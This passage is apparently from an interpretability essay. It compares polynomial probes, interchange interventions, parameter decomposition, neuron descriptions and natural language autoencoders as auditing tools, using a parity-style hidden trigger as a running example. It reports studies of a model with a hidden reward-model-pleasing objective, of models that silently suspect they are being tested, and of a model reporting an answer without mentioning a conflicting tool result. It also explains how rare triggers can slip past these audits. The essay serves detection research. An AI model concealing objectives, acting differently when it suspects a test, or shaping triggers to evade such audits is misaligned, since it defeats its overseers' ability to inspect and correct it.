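|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
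| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear one by 0.04 to 1.35 points overall, and by up to 10% on particular categories of harm. A linear probe can therefore detect most of what marks these prompts as harmful.

A degree-k term can express a k-bit parity exactly. For two bits in plus/minus form,

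x₁x₂ = [(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²]/4

which uses two of the 64 squares. Five bits take 16 fifth powers. Six bits are out of reach if the model has stored them only separately. To see why, average the probe's score over all inputs with the same number of bits on. The result is a polynomial of degree at most five in that number. To separate odd counts from even ones between 0 and 6, it would have to cross the threshold six times, and a polynomial of degree five can cross it at most five times.

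Finding the right weights is much harder than expressing them. With 1,000 candidate properties, gradient descent is subject to the same bound of about 825 million queries as any other learner that works from averages. Oldfield and colleagues train the linear part first, freeze it, add the squares, and so on. This schedule suits a function with the staircase property, but it doesn't help with a pure five-bit parity, because there is nothing to learn in the first four stages.

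The probe can also run as a cascade, which saves compute by adding higher-degree terms only when the score so far is uncertain. A request for running shoes would get a clearly harmless score from the linear part, so the cascade would stop before computing any higher-degree terms.

Averaging over the prompt has the advantage of letting this probe combine properties that appear at different tokens. In the program that records a length in metres and later treats it as feet, both choices of unit enter the same vector z, so a squared term can multiply them. But in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a property that appears at one token enters the average at a thousandth of its strength, so the product of two such properties has only a millionth of its original strength.

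The quadratic part of the score can also be split exactly into contributions from pairs of activation entries. For a request for nuclear bomb instructions, the score up to degree two was 18.11, but the strongest pairs that Oldfield and colleagues plot added only 0.005 each, so a person could not read the explanation. The researchers suggest applying the same polynomials to SAE latents, which have labels.

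### When the probe does the computing

When a nonlinear probe succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the model computed the answer or the probe did. Interventions seem to avoid this problem. Researchers propose an algorithm that the network might follow, run the network on two inputs, and copy the part of the activation that should hold some intermediate value from one run into the other. If the output changes to what the algorithm would give with the copied value, they conclude that this part holds the value. They can also apply an invertible function φ to the activations before the swap and undo it afterward.

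This test can go wrong if φ is nonlinear. Suppose the activation holds two separate bits, the network will later output their XOR, and

φ(b₁, b₂) = (b₁ XOR b₂, b₂)

φ maps the input 00 to (0, 0) and the input 10 to (1, 0). Replacing the first entry of (0, 0) with the 1 from (1, 0) gives (1, 0), which the inverse of φ maps back to the bits 10. The network then outputs 1, as predicted. The prediction holds for every pair of inputs, so the test finds an XOR that φ computed, in an activation where the network hasn't computed one.

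*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this problem is general. If φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. This is because φ can act as a giant lookup table. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every output can be reached from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

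The theorem only shows that a suitable φ exists, and a φ that is just a lookup table may fail on new inputs. But Sutter and colleagues also trained such functions and tested them on held-out data. One task was to decide whether (a = b) = (c = d), the negated XOR of two equalities. When φ was linear, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer of a small trained network. A nonlinear φ was nearly perfect in every layer, and its accuracy exceeded 80% even when the network had random weights.

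Language models gave the same result on a task that involved completing sentences like "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. A nonlinear φ matched the proposed algorithm perfectly in untrained Pythia models, which cannot do the task at all. As the largest of these models trained, simpler functions became sufficient, but a linear φ came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. How complex φ needs to be is therefore more informative than the fact that some φ works.

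The usual response is to limit the probe. Some researchers use a control task, such as Nadaf's comparison with shuffled labels. Others measure accuracy against the probe's size, or count the bits needed to describe both the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers debated these remedies without settling on a principled choice. The controls catch a probe that memorises its answers, but they can miss a small quadratic probe that computes XOR by multiplying two stored bits, because it has too few parameters to fit random labels.

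This dilemma matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model itself will act on. A developer who only wants an alarm can mostly ignore it, because an alarm that is right on new inputs is just as useful whether the model or the probe multiplied the bits.

### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition is a way to find a computation in a network's weights, rather than its result in the activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed splitting the weights into components that add up to the original weights, with as few components as possible needed on any one input. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method took too much computation to use on anything but toy models.

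Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by building each weight matrix W from simpler pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each piece computes the inner product of its input with a vector V and writes the result along a vector U. For every piece and every input, a small trained network estimates a causal importance g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the model's output to stay the same, while a penalty pushes g towards 0. A piece can therefore have a low g only if removing it, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.

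This is a natural way to describe the hand-built parity circuit. All k hidden units receive the same sum, so the layer's first matrix is a single piece, and its V is the sum of the k bit directions. The second matrix, which combines the hidden units, is also a single piece. Two pieces would describe a ten-bit parity, while a dictionary would need 512 pattern detectors. An auditor could identify the ten bits by checking which stored properties overlap with V.

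The random multipliers matter in this example. Suppose two bits are on, so the correct output is 0. Deleting the first piece changes the sum from 2 to 0 and leaves the output at 0, so the piece looks unnecessary. Halving it changes the sum to 1 and the output to 1, which shows that the piece is in use.

Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms in toy models of superposition and of computations spread over several layers. None of these models computed a parity. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the method to small transformers. In the largest test so far, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. As well as using random multipliers, it searched for the most damaging ones. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and each token position needed 205 of them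 on average.

The table shows how well the pieces replace the original weights. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that would produce a model with the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

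The pieces the method marks as needed therefore leave out much of what the model does. The decomposition also breaks down under a thorough search for damaging multipliers. The KL divergence between its outputs and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160 steps, compared with 67 when all the weights are deleted. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but they don't consider the method robust at 160 steps.

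The method seems to avoid replacing one mechanism with a list of cases. With eight times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly every latent they were given. The pieces and a small remainder also add up to the true weights, so together they compute whatever the layer computes. A transcoder can get a case wrong if its training data never included it, such as three bits being on at once.

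A rare trigger could still go unnoticed. If its mechanism never affects the output on the texts used for the decomposition, all its pieces can have g = 0, and training doesn't favor separating them from the other weights that are unnecessary for those texts.

The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about, but outside use has barely begun. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, fine-tuned the same small model through selected pieces and got better results after switching to the one piece whose label mentioned only German.

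### Clear neurons and unclear combinations

Sparse dictionaries became popular partly because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In 2023, an automated interpretability project that Nick Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The tools soon improved, and in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published automatically generated descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. These descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures.

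Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now argues that most neurons were never as tangled as they seemed. In modern models, a neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, the essay estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as a single job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so it could be counted as having one job or several.

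A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass raised the loss by 2.9%. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. When a neuron was deleted, using its description to simulate its strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

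These results are a real improvement on 1.7%, but the tests are fairly easy. Telling a neuron's preferred text from random text is easier than telling it from similar text that doesn't activate the neuron. A 2.9% rise in loss may also be more serious than it sounds, since a 4.8% rise in the 67-million-parameter model was equivalent to losing nearly three quarters of its training compute.

Both studies come from Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in making models interpretable, and Cammarata worked on both. In a short reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but asks which texts the results rest on. The post suggests testing several kinds of text, including patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts and jailbreaks. It also proposes that an explanation of a model's behaviour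 should be more informative than reading the prompt.

Understanding every neuron perfectly would not be enough to reveal a parity. In the hand-built circuit for the shopping assistant, each of the five hidden units simply detects whether at least a certain number of properties hold, and none computes parity.

Descriptions based on strong activations would make matters worse. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of activation or below the 3rd. In our example, about 3% of requests (1 in 32) have all five properties, and all five units fire most strongly on exactly those requests. A tool that used only the top 3% of activations would give all five units the same label, "French, number, city, question mark, returning customer", and an auditor would mistake the circuit for an AND.

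Weak activations also matter more in a parity circuit than in most others. When two properties hold, only the second unit's weaker activation brings the output back to 0, so an auditor who discards that activation gets an output of 2.

Tigges and colleagues go beyond labels by tracing which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. For the parity circuit, this tracing could show that the five units share the same inputs and feed the same output with alternating signs. An auditor would learn more from those connections than from accurate labels.

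### Explanations in words

The remaining tools turn an activation directly into words. The J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*) does this with one linear map per layer. It builds the map from Jacobians, which measure how small changes at that layer affect the model's later activity. For a parity that the model hasn't computed yet, these effects average to zero, because turning on the first of two bits raises their XOR when the second bit is off and lowers it when the second is on. The J++ lens first averages within clusters of similar activations, which might separate the two cases, but then merges the clusters into a single linear map.

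A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has no such restriction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built each NLA from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. The two train together, and the verbaliser's reward is higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. This objective does not require readable text, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

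The descriptions have been useful in audits. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions showed that the model had treated the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. That led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate method based on sparse features gave the same result.

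Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave AI agents the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that pursues high scores from reward models. Agents with an NLA could identify the hidden objective even without access to the training data. SAEs trained on the same kind of general text did not reliably help. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. However, NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned the individual habits but not the objective.

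The descriptions also contain many false statements. An NLA's description of a text about Korean history might name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than specific details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The error rate stayed roughly flat during training, so more training may not lower it. These results cover only claims about the input text, and there is usually no ground truth for claims about what the model believes.

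Part of the evidence is therefore indirect. The researchers used the NLA to read 50 tokens from each transcript for signs that Claude suspected a test. The rate of detected suspicion exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test. On ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%, all from two conversations about designing evaluations. The rate fell, as expected, when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. On the blackmail test, however, the NLA found suspicion less often than Claude stated it openly, so a low rate does not rule out suspicion.

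An NLA could in principle report a parity before the model has computed it. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it can read properties that no linear probe could, and it could work out their parity itself. But training does little to encourage this. Before layer 20 of the shopping assistant, a description that lists the five properties already contains everything the reconstructor needs, so adding "an odd number of these hold" would not improve the reconstruction. If the verbaliser did add it, the statement would be the verbaliser's own inference, just as φ supplied the XOR in the swapping test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list this kind of inference among their main worries about faithfulness.

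After layer 20, the parity has its own direction, and the description could earn some reward for mentioning it. But the NLA already leaves out 20–40% of the variation, and one direction among thousands may contribute very little. The property also has no ordinary name. The researchers raise a similar concern about backdoors, since a model may be unable to describe a trigger even when other methods can detect it.

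An NLA could still help the auditor of the shopping assistant. If the customer's history and the question mark kept appearing in its descriptions while the model was choosing between two brands, the auditor could try switching each of them on and off, which would reveal the parity. The auditor would have to choose which tokens to examine, because each activation's description is about 500 tokens long, and examining every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens.
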